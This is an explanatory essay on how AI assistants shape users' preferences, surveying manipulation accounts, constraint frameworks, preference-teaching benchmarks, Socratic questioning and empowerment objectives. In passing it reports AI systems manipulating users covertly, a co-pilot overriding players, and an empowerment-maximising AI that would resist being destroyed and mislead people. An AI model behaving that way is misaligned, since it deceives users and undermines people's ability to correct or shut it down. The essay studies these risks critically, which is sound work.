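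The baseline also becomes harder to estimate the longer someone uses an assistant. After a month, a company could compare users with similar people who had to wait for the product. After ten years, nobody would know what Ana would have been like without her assistant, and the people around her would have assistants of their own. If her neighbour recommended the choir because his assistant had enrolled him in it, AI would influence her even if she had no assistant.

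### Judging the way a preference changed

Friends, teachers and books change people a great deal without wronging them, so the size of a change can't be the whole problem. In *The Problem of Legitimate Value Change* (2024), Nora Ammann argues that because people's values are malleable, an AI system can go wrong both by causing illegitimate changes and by preventing legitimate ones. This covers both Bob's conversion and the lock-in described in the previous section, but leaves open what makes a change legitimate.

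Manipulation is the clearest case of illegitimate influence. *Online Manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2018) defines it as hidden influence that exploits weaknesses in how someone makes decisions. On this account, manipulation is wrong because it bypasses a person's judgement instead of appealing to it. Schools that try to make their pupils fair and tolerant and campaigns that discourage smoking also shape people on purpose, but they do so openly.

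It isn't obvious how the concept of manipulation applies to software, which may have no intentions. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan, Ashton and Krueger, 2023) suggests that a system manipulates people if it acts as if it were pursuing an incentive to change them intentionally and covertly. Investigators could then look for manipulation by examining what training rewarded and how the system behaves, without settling whether it has a mind. The definition doesn't require harm, so a system that covertly steered people towards eating more vegetables would still be manipulating them.

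Both accounts depend on what counts as hidden. In Anthropic's trial with 50 analysts, the agent argued openly and honestly, and anyone could check its arguments, but the analysts didn't know that a coin flip had determined which side it would take. The agent meets a standard of openness that requires only that people can see the reasons, but not one that also requires them to know why they are hearing these reasons and not others. The stricter standard seems better for commercial assistants, since a studio that pays commission could easily supply true and relevant reasons for taking up pottery.

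Being open about influence may not weaken it, however. Warning people about a biased writing assistant did not reduce its effect on their opinions. A company could disclose everything, and so avoid the charge of manipulation, while its product changed people as much as before. Accidental drift, like that in the news recommender, doesn't count as manipulation either, because the system no longer has any incentive to cause it. Limits on influence therefore need to include more than a ban on manipulation.

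### Five constraints on an assistant

Kanwal and Tran assume that an assistant can't avoid influencing people, so they would restrict how it does so. The assistant would maximise its best estimate of the person's well-being over their whole interaction, subject to five constraints, which they call meta-preferences. But a designer's constraint is a second-order preference of the user only if the user holds it.

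*Inner coherence* limits conflict between the layers of what someone wants, from passing urges through practical goals to identity and values. A person might take on more work to support their family, only for the hours to keep them away from it. An assistant should not make such conflicts worse. But it could also end a conflict by removing the more demanding side. The lapsed vegetarian would feel no tension at dinner if the adviser had talked them out of caring about animals.

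*Reflective endorsement* requires that the person would not, looking back, reject what happened. If τ is the whole history and θ_T the person's preference state at the end of it, the condition is

$$D_{\text{refl}}(\tau; \theta_T) \le \varepsilon_{\text{refl}}$$

*D* measures how dissatisfied the person is in hindsight, and is high if they can see a readily available alternative that they would have preferred. The designer tolerates dissatisfaction up to the limit ε. Because *D* depends on the person's final preferences, this condition has the same weakness as final reward, and would be met if Bob ended up as a contented conspiracy theorist.

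*Bounded influence* limits how far the assistant may move someone. It compares the person's expected preference state under the assistant's policy π with the one under a baseline policy π₀:

$$\Delta(t) = d\big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\theta_t],\, \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[\theta_t]\big), \qquad \sum_{t=0}^{T} \Delta(t) \le B, \qquad \Delta(t) \le \delta_{\max}$$

Here *d* is a measure of distance, *B* is a budget for the total over time, and δ_max is a cap at each step. The baseline could be inaction or, for an educational assistant, what a human tutor would have done.

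The formula has two weaknesses. Kanwal and Tran present the cap as a limit on speed, but Δ(*t*) is the whole gap at time *t*, so an assistant could move someone all the way to the cap in a single step. The formula also compares averages. Suppose Ana's taste is +1 if she loves pottery, −1 if she loves the choir and 0 if she has no view, and that without the assistant it would have stayed at 0. If the assistant picks her class by tossing a coin, her expected taste is 0, so the formula registers no influence, although she is certain to end up at +1 or −1. Carroll and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing the full range of possible outcomes when they define influence.

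*Epistemic integrity* requires that the expected error in each factual belief behind a person's preferences not grow from one step to the next. Kanwal and Tran mention their own finding that inaccurate folk theories can shape what students want from their education, and that students want different things once someone corrects those theories. The constraint covers facts, not moral disagreements. It forbids misleading people but does not require the assistant to inform them. The model that learned to leave out the risks of smoking could satisfy the constraint, because its users knew no less afterwards.

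*Empowerment under uncertainty* applies when the assistant is unsure what someone wants, or when that person's preferences are unstable or in conflict. The assistant should then keep the person's options open, including their ability to form and revise their own views. Other researchers measure empowerment by how strongly an agent's actions affect which future states it can reach. Kanwal and Tran offer no formula of their own, but they argue that this measure is not enough for people, whose beliefs and preferences can narrow while their outward options stay the same.

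For Bob, the budget can be set to permit or forbid almost anything. If his natural state counts as 0 and conversion as 1, keeping him converted for ten steps uses 10 units. A budget of 9 forbids this, and a budget of 10 allows it if the cap is at least 1. Epistemic integrity rules out his conversion more firmly, because conspiracy theories tend to be false. That protection disappears when the assistant tells no lies, as with Ana's classes.

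Kanwal and Tran acknowledge that they leave most such choices open, including the layers of preference, the measures of conflict, dissatisfaction and distance, the tolerances, the baseline policy and the way to estimate factual error. Two developers could both follow the framework and build assistants that treat Bob in opposite ways. The framework is more useful as a list of what a developer has to decide and defend. To guide those decisions, Kanwal and Tran suggest that requirements should become stricter the more influence a system has.

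### Influencing the preferences that judge influence

If people's second-order preferences decide which influence is acceptable, an assistant could influence those preferences too. The converted Bob wants the system to show him conspiracy theories even if he stops believing in them, so in effect he wants it to convert him again. This is another case of manipulated endorsement, because people's approval of a change may only reflect how thoroughly it changed them.

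The economist David George replies, as Carroll and colleagues report, that most influence changes what people want but not what they want to want (their second-order preferences). Someone whom advertising has turned into a smoker often still wishes not to smoke, and that wish gives him grounds to condemn the advertising. Even if second-order preferences change too, people can still judge the influence as long as the two kinds of preference don't change together.

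This describes cigarettes well, but it may not hold for an assistant that learns from approval. If developers train it on whether users endorse how it changes their wants, it scores best when a user's wants and their opinion of those wants change together. The more weight training gives to these second-order preferences, the less safe it is to assume that they stay the same.

Some limits on an assistant's influence don't depend on whether the user approves of the result. An auditor can check whether the assistant took a commission, stated something false or made it difficult to cancel without asking the user, and these facts stay the same even if the user comes to love the result. Election law works similarly. Campaigns change what voters want, including what they want in a candidate, but a court can punish hidden funding without knowing how people would have voted otherwise.

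This reply requires someone to choose the rules. If users' own preferences can't be trusted to settle them, the choice has to rest on other grounds, such as the view that it is wrong to deceive people even if they end up glad. Preference-satisfaction alignment was attractive because the developer didn't have to take a stand on such questions, so the developer can avoid the circularity only by giving up some of that neutrality.

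Users can still help decide which influence is acceptable. Carroll and colleagues note that their model can't directly represent a preference about being influenced, and suggest letting reward functions score changes from one preference state to another. Ana could then rate "I became a potter because the choir was full" above "I became a potter because the studio paid", although both leave her with the same preference for pottery. If she gave these ratings before the assistant booked anything, her later enthusiasm could not have influenced them.

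### Which class the assistant may book

In version C, the comparison depends on what Ana would have done without the assistant. If she would have stayed at home and formed no view of the two classes, natural shifts reward has no ranking of them to use, and the constrained objective forbids both because either would give her a preference she would not otherwise have had.

Now suppose that the pottery studio advertises all over her neighbourhood, so that without the assistant she would have a 70 per cent chance of trying pottery first and a 30 per cent chance of trying the choir. The constrained objective then lets the assistant enrol her only if it chooses between the two at random with the same odds, and does so at the time she would have joined anyway. Even an assistant that took no commission would therefore reproduce the effect of the studio's advertising.

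Unambiguous desirability gives yet another answer. After a term of either class, Ana would rate that class 8 and the other one 3. If every version of her rates an evening at home at 2, both classes pass, and the assistant may book either. If every version rates an evening at home at 4, neither passes, because after a term of choir she would rather stay in than do pottery, and after a term of pottery she would rather stay in than sing. Pottery is then forbidden because of a preference Ana would have only if the assistant booked the choir. Bykvist would ignore that preference, and he seems right to, because nobody who has it would have to spend her evenings at pottery.

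Rules about the assistant's conduct fit the case better, since they don't require anyone to know what Ana would have become. Under these rules, the assistant may not take the studio's money without telling her, describe the choir as harder to join than it is, or let her place there lapse without mentioning it. It could still honestly book either class, and the rules give it no reason to prefer one.

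The assistant could toss a coin to choose between the two classes and tell her so. The booking would influence her as much as any other, but nobody with something to sell would have picked which of the two she took. Tossing a coin would also avoid sending every user with free evenings to the same hobby, which could easily happen if an assistant's defaults are as uniform as those of the agent in Anthropic's trial. It would weaken Pettigrew's worry about powerful institutions shaping what people want, but not remove it, because the company would still have chosen the two classes.

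## Assistants that help people form their own preferences

Rules about an assistant's conduct allow it to book Ana into either class, and it could choose between them by tossing a coin. Under both approaches, she has no view of the classes until the booking leads her to form one. The assistant could instead help her form a view before booking. Proposals for doing this differ in what the assistant would supply, such as information, questions or more options.

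### Features a shopper has never heard of

When a request is vague, most shopping agents ask questions, which helps only if the shopper knows the answers. *Beyond expert users* (Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin, 2026) gives the example of someone buying hiking boots who can state a size and a budget but has never heard of lug depth, which affects which terrain the boots are safe on. Asking this shopper how deep the lugs should be doesn't help until someone explains what lugs do.

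Their model of such users, COPREF, borrows a distinction from economics. Some features, such as price, are *search* features, and a question is enough to bring out a preference about them. For *experience* features, people need to see examples before they know what they like. For *credence* features, such as the choice between two similar fabrics, they need an explanation. The same feature can be of different kinds for different people. If *S*ₜ is the set of features on which the user has a view at turn *t*, the agent's next message can add to it:

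$$S_{t+1} = S_t \cup \{\text{features the message raises in a way that suits their kind}\}$$

For the boot buyer, a question about lug depth adds nothing to the set, but an explanation adds lug depth.

To check the model, the researchers asked 25 people to imagine buying a sweater and questioned them about ten features, such as neckline and material. Participants could answer, ask for examples or ask for an explanation, and everyone asked for help at least once. They then stated a preference in 85 per cent of cases after seeing examples and in 75 per cent after an explanation. However, the researchers counted any written preference. Lichtenstein and Slovic's students also answered every question about their bets, and many of their answers conflicted. The results therefore show that help lets people answer, but they don't show whether those answers will last.

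COSHOP, a benchmark built on the model, tests agents on 300 simulated users. Each user is based on a real person's history of buying clothes or rating films or books. One item that the person bought or rated highly is the hidden target. The agent talks with the user for up to five turns, searches the catalogue and recommends five items. A language model playing the user then picks one, using only the features on which the user has formed a view. The agent succeeds if the pick is the target, so it has to find the item and teach the user enough to recognise it.

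The five models tested were much better at finding items than at teaching users. Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 94.3 per cent accuracy when it received a full list of preferences at the start, but only 27.6 per cent when users had to learn their preferences in conversation. The best conversational result in any catalogue was GPT-5.2's 56 per cent on clothing. No model exceeded 46 per cent on films or 20 per cent on books.

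Clarifying questions were part of the problem. GPT-5.2 averaged 57 per cent with users who could answer any question, but 27.7 per cent with users who needed examples or explanations for some features. A fifth of its questions asked users to confirm something they had already said. The typical conversation with any model contained no explanations, although the agents' instructions summarised the theory behind the benchmark. Agents showed examples, but often described them by features the user already knew about. When the researchers replaced these descriptions with complete catalogue descriptions, GPT-4.1 mini's average accuracy rose from 36 to 46 per cent.

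Part of the shortfall may be marking error, because another model identified which features each message had raised and was correct for only 74 per cent of questions. Newer agents may also do better. But even an agent that searches well can't help with features that need explaining if it never explains anything.

COSHOP's users resemble Ana in version B. They don't yet know what they want, but the target already determines every preference they can learn. COPREF also assumes that a preference never changes once formed. The benchmark therefore can't detect whether an explanation steers someone. Even true explanations can steer real people. Someone who learns that a pot takes weeks to dry and fire may start to care about quick results, which they had never considered before. Researchers could measure this effect by randomly varying which features an agent explains first and checking whether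 that changes what people buy.

### Asking for reasons before accepting a change

Lang's proposal, which he calls co-reasoning, concerns people who already had a view and seem to have changed it. It is meant to answer the Anchoring Problem, which is how to choose between a user's original values and their latest ones. In co-reasoning, the adviser and the user owe each other reasons. The adviser can point to patterns in what the user has said and done, while the user can introspect and knows their own life, most of which the adviser can't see.

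Suppose the man who believed in giving away most of his spare income tells his adviser that the principle demands too much. The adviser might ask what he was thinking and feeling when it last suggested a donation, or whether he has ever lived up to an ideal that seemed too demanding at first. A sudden, large and unexplained change calls for more justification than a small one with an obvious cause. The user has to justify the claim that his values have changed, but not the new values themselves, and the adviser has to explain any scepticism.

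The adviser can decline to revise its picture of the user until he supports the change, but it cannot veto what he does. Lang thinks the decision must stay with the user because people partly decide what to aspire to, and nobody can do this for them. He quotes the philosopher Agnes Callard, who says a mentor cannot "implant a love of music" in a student.

This friction takes time and can be paternalistic. An adviser that declines to update a record does little harm if it still follows instructions, but it does more if its advice keeps pushing an ideal the user has dropped. People can also change without being able to say why. Lang accepts this and would have the adviser wait for more evidence in such cases, but that disadvantages people who are bad at explaining themselves. Resistance can also stop people who remain free to go ahead, as it stopped some participants in Yang's letter-writing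 experiment.

Lang suggests letting users choose how forceful their adviser should be. By default, the adviser would use only text and state facts in a way that biases the user as little as possible. This answers much of the charge of paternalism, because a user who chose a demanding adviser has agreed to the friction it creates.

### Questions in place of nudges

In *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents*, Koralus (2025) starts from a dilemma. People who face ever more complicated choices without help may become unable to act effectively, but if they let AI frame their choices, they may stop governing themselves. He accepts that people need some defaults, because nobody can consider every choice, but he criticizes the idea that AI should nudge each person towards what is good for them.

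He has two main objections. The first is that personalised nudges are hard to hold to account. If one person's assistant warns about sugar and another's doesn't, the two people have no shared experience to complain about. The second is that nudges can weaken people's ability to adapt. Employees who never had to think about their pensions may be less prepared when the pension system changes. A default that is right for most people today could therefore leave them worse at choosing for themselves later.

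Koralus wants assistants to work more like Socrates, using questions to help people test their views. He argues that a change of mind can be a person's own even if someone else's question prompted it. For example, someone may think that knowledge is the same as a true belief held for good reasons. Then a philosopher asks about a person who correctly believes it is noon because a stopped clock happens to show twelve. Most people decide for themselves that this isn't knowledge.

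Koralus calls the aim erotetic equilibrium, from the Greek word for a question. A judgement is in equilibrium if the person would still hold it after considering an appropriate range of questions. They should respond to questions that come up, but they don't have to go through all of them, which would be paralysing. Koralus describes ordering fish and vegetables in a hurry, a choice he would also make after careful thought. If the delivery app displays what is most popular that day, he may order that instead for fear of missing out, a reason he would not stand by on reflection. The display moves him away from equilibrium without removing any of his options.

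His model for the assistant is a philosophy tutor, who makes sure a student considers the central questions but doesn't argue for a particular answer. Tutor and student can end up disagreeing, with both their views in equilibrium.

An assistant can also steer a user by choosing which questions to ask. Koralus acknowledges that questions can manipulate and that a tutor's own views affect which ones come up. He responds that the assistant must itself be trying to help the user reach equilibrium, but a user can't easily check this. Lang doubts that a Socratic AI could be neutral about values, since something has to determine what it asks. Rahman and colleagues' chatbots came close to the Socratic ideal because they were instructed never to recommend anything, but they still briefly shifted people's values.

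Equilibrium also allows more than one answer in version C. If Ana came to love pottery, her preference might survive every reasonable question, including whether she would have loved the choir as much. She could answer, "Probably, but I'm a potter now," and her preference would remain stable. The same would be true if she had become a singer.

### Counting the futures a person can reach

The most mathematical proposal avoids guessing what people want. An assistant would increase their *empowerment*, which roughly means how many different futures they can bring about. Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, used an existing definition of the empowerment of a situation *s*:

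$$\mathcal{E}(s) = \max_{p}\; I(A; S_T \mid s)$$

*A* is a sequence of the person's actions, *S*_T is the state of the world *T* steps later, and *I* measures how much knowing the actions reduces uncertainty about that state. The maximum is over all ways *p* of choosing the actions. If each sequence of actions always leads to the same state, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different states the person can reach.

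Du and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that controls four doors, A to D. Opening B and C lets the person go through either door or stay put, which makes three outcomes and log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits of empowerment. Opening A and D as well adds no empowerment, because the person doesn't fit through A, and D leads to the same place as C.

They compared this approach with guessing a person's goal. In one simulation, four blocks trapped a person, and a robot could move the blocks. When the robot knew that the goal was one of two places, the person always reached it, in 2.6 steps on average. When the robot's list of possible goals left out the true one, the success rate fell to 55 per cent, partly because the robot sometimes put a block on the goal. When the robot maximised empowerment instead, the person always reached the goal but needed 4.8 steps. Guessing therefore worked better only when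 the robot's list included the true goal.

They also had 20 people play a game of landing a spacecraft with an AI co-pilot. Players landed successfully 17 per cent of the time with an ordinary co-pilot and 33 per cent with one whose training rewarded an approximate measure of empowerment. But when the researchers gave this reward too much weight, the co-pilot tended to override the player and hover. A hovering craft can still land almost anywhere, but the player can't land it while the co-pilot is overriding them.

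Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, made the idea easier to apply by measuring the influence people have when they behave as they actually do, not as they would if they were maximising their influence. This *effective empowerment* is

$$\mathcal{E} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, I(a_t; s^+ \mid s_t)\Big]$$

Here *a*ₜ is the person's action at step *t*, *s*⁺ is a state some random time later, and γ is a number below 1 that gives later steps less weight. Myers and colleagues prove that, with a long enough horizon, maximising this quantity guarantees people a certain level of success on average. The proof assumes their possible goals are spread evenly over everything that could happen. Real people care about a few outcomes and not at all about most others, so we can infer little from the guarantee about any one person.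 *The Geometry of Empowerment* (2026) cites a paper by Evan Ellis and colleagues that applies the approach to language-model agents.

Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, count goals instead of states. Their measure of a person's power is

$$W(s) = \log_2 \sum_{g} V(s, g)^2$$

*V*(*s*, *g*) is the probability that the person would achieve *g* if it were their goal, allowing for human error. Squaring these probabilities favours options people can rely on. For example, someone choosing between two certain outcomes has log₂ 2 = 1 bit of power, while someone choosing between two coin tosses, with four different results in all, has log₂(4 × ¼) = 0 bits.

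The formula also addresses the objection that more options aren't always better. Suppose each option on a menu fulfils a different goal, and people are more likely to pick the wrong option from a longer menu. The best number of options is then about *e*^β − 1, where β measures how reliably people choose. When β is 2, this is about six, which gives the person 1.09 bits of power. A menu of two gives 0.63 bits and a menu of twenty only 0.65. An assistant that maximised Du and colleagues' measure would instead offer as many options as possible.

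The same reasoning limits how often the assistant should ask for confirmation. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) considers someone who gives the wrong answer 10 per cent of the time and slightly prefers to get things done sooner. By the paper's formula, this person's ability to get what they want scores 0.89 if the assistant obeys at once, 0.96 if it asks for confirmation once, and slightly less than 0.96 if it asks twice. Being asked to confirm can therefore be worth the delay even for people who know exactly what they want.

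The objective also has less attractive consequences. Heitzig and Potham expect that such an AI would usually stop people from destroying it, because they would permanently lose its help. It might also mislead people about how others will behave if doing so helped everyone reach more goals.

A deeper problem for Ana is that the formula counts the goals she could achieve, whether or not she is able to want them. Suppose her possible goals are a term of pottery, a term in the choir and evenings at home. If she could achieve any of them for certain, she has 1.58 bits of power. If the assistant enrols her in pottery and the choir's last place goes to someone else, she can still cancel and stay at home, but her power falls to 1 bit. The objective therefore gives the assistant a reason to keep a place in the choir open for her. But suppose she spends a term at pottery and the choir still has room.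 Her power is again 1.58 bits, although she now rates the choir 3 out of 10 and would never join. Kanwal and Tran warned about this gap in such measures.

The result also depends on how the designer divides possible futures into goals. If making bowls, mugs, vases and tiles counts as four goals and singing counts as one, a pottery class alone is worth 2 bits and a choir alone is worth 0. Heitzig and Potham list the choice of possible goals among the things that could go wrong. They also suggest a compromise in which the assistant gradually gives more weight to goals the person seems to have. This would make the assistant more useful but bring back the problem of an assistant that influences the goals it is learning.

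### What a good assistant owes people

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that developers should align an AI system with norms that suit its role, and that a general-purpose assistant should live up to the ideal of a good assistant. In their sketch, such an assistant admits its uncertainty about what people want. When someone faces a choice between options that are hard to compare, it helps them make an informed choice without pretending to know which option is better. It doesn't manipulate people, but lets their values change through acceptable kinds of exploration and reflection. It also respects other people and may refuse to help harm them.

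They point out that developers already do something similar. People who rate responses for RLHF usually judge whether a response is helpful, harmless or truthful, not whether they would enjoy it. Their ratings are then evidence about a standard that developers train the model to meet. An assistant would still learn that a particular user prefers window seats, but it wouldn't base its idea of good assistance on that user's reactions.

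Like rules about commissions and honesty, this partly protects people from an assistant that influences its own feedback. Kanwal and Tran's five constraints also limit what an assistant may do, but Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say more about what should give such limits their authority. They want the people affected to negotiate the norms, so that people with different values can all accept them. In Ana's case, those affected would include the pottery studio and the choir, since an assistant with millions of users could fill one and empty the other. Agreeing on a few rules should also be easier than ranking every possible outcome for everybody.

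The obvious difficulty is who sets the norms. Few users will ever negotiate with an AI company, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues allow developers to follow norms that people would hypothetically agree to. At present, the company would usually judge what those norms are. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call for democratic bodies with authority over AI systems and for more public participation in design. Where people can't agree, they suggest that each could use a separate assistant, as long as this does little harm to others.

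That fallback suits hobbies fairly well. One person could have an assistant that books things, and another could have one that asks questions first. The fallback works less well for norms about influence, because a person's choice of assistant can also be influenced. "Acceptable" exploration also needs a definition, and people disagree about that for much the same reasons they disagree about autonomy.

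### What Ana's assistant would do

In version A, all the proposals can work easily, because Ana already wants to do pottery and will say so if the assistant asks. In version B, examples and questions could help her settle on pottery sooner while leaving the conclusion to her. The proposals differ more in version C:

| Proposal | What the assistant would do in version C | What could still go wrong |
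|---|---|---|
| Teaching, as Saracay and colleagues suggest | Describe both classes in detail and show her examples | The details it picks could decide which class she prefers |
| Co-reasoning (Lang) | Discuss what she wants from her evenings, and later ask why if she suddenly drops pottery | She has few reasons to discuss yet, and the questions take time |
| Socratic questions (Koralus) | Ask what a considered choice of class should take into account | Love of either class could survive the questions |
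| Empowerment (Heitzig and Potham) | Keep both places available and confirm before committing her | It ignores whether she could still come to want the other class |
| Role norms (Zhi-Xuan and colleagues) | Admit that it can't tell which class is better, and follow agreed rules on matters such as commissions | Someone has to write the rules |

Most of these approaches require some effort from Ana. If she had told the assistant that she didn't mind what it booked, a long discussion of how she wants to spend her evenings would be unwelcome, and insisting on it would override a decision that was clearly hers. The assistant could offer once to help her work out what she wants, and book a class if she declined.

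If she accepts the offer, a trial session of each class is probably the most useful help, because it shows her things that a description can't. COPREF treats seeing an example as enough to reveal a preference that already exists. In version C, one evening at the wheel might begin to create the preference. The assistant could therefore choose the order of the sessions by coin flip and ask which class she prefers only after she has tried both, so that she doesn't commit to the first before trying the second.
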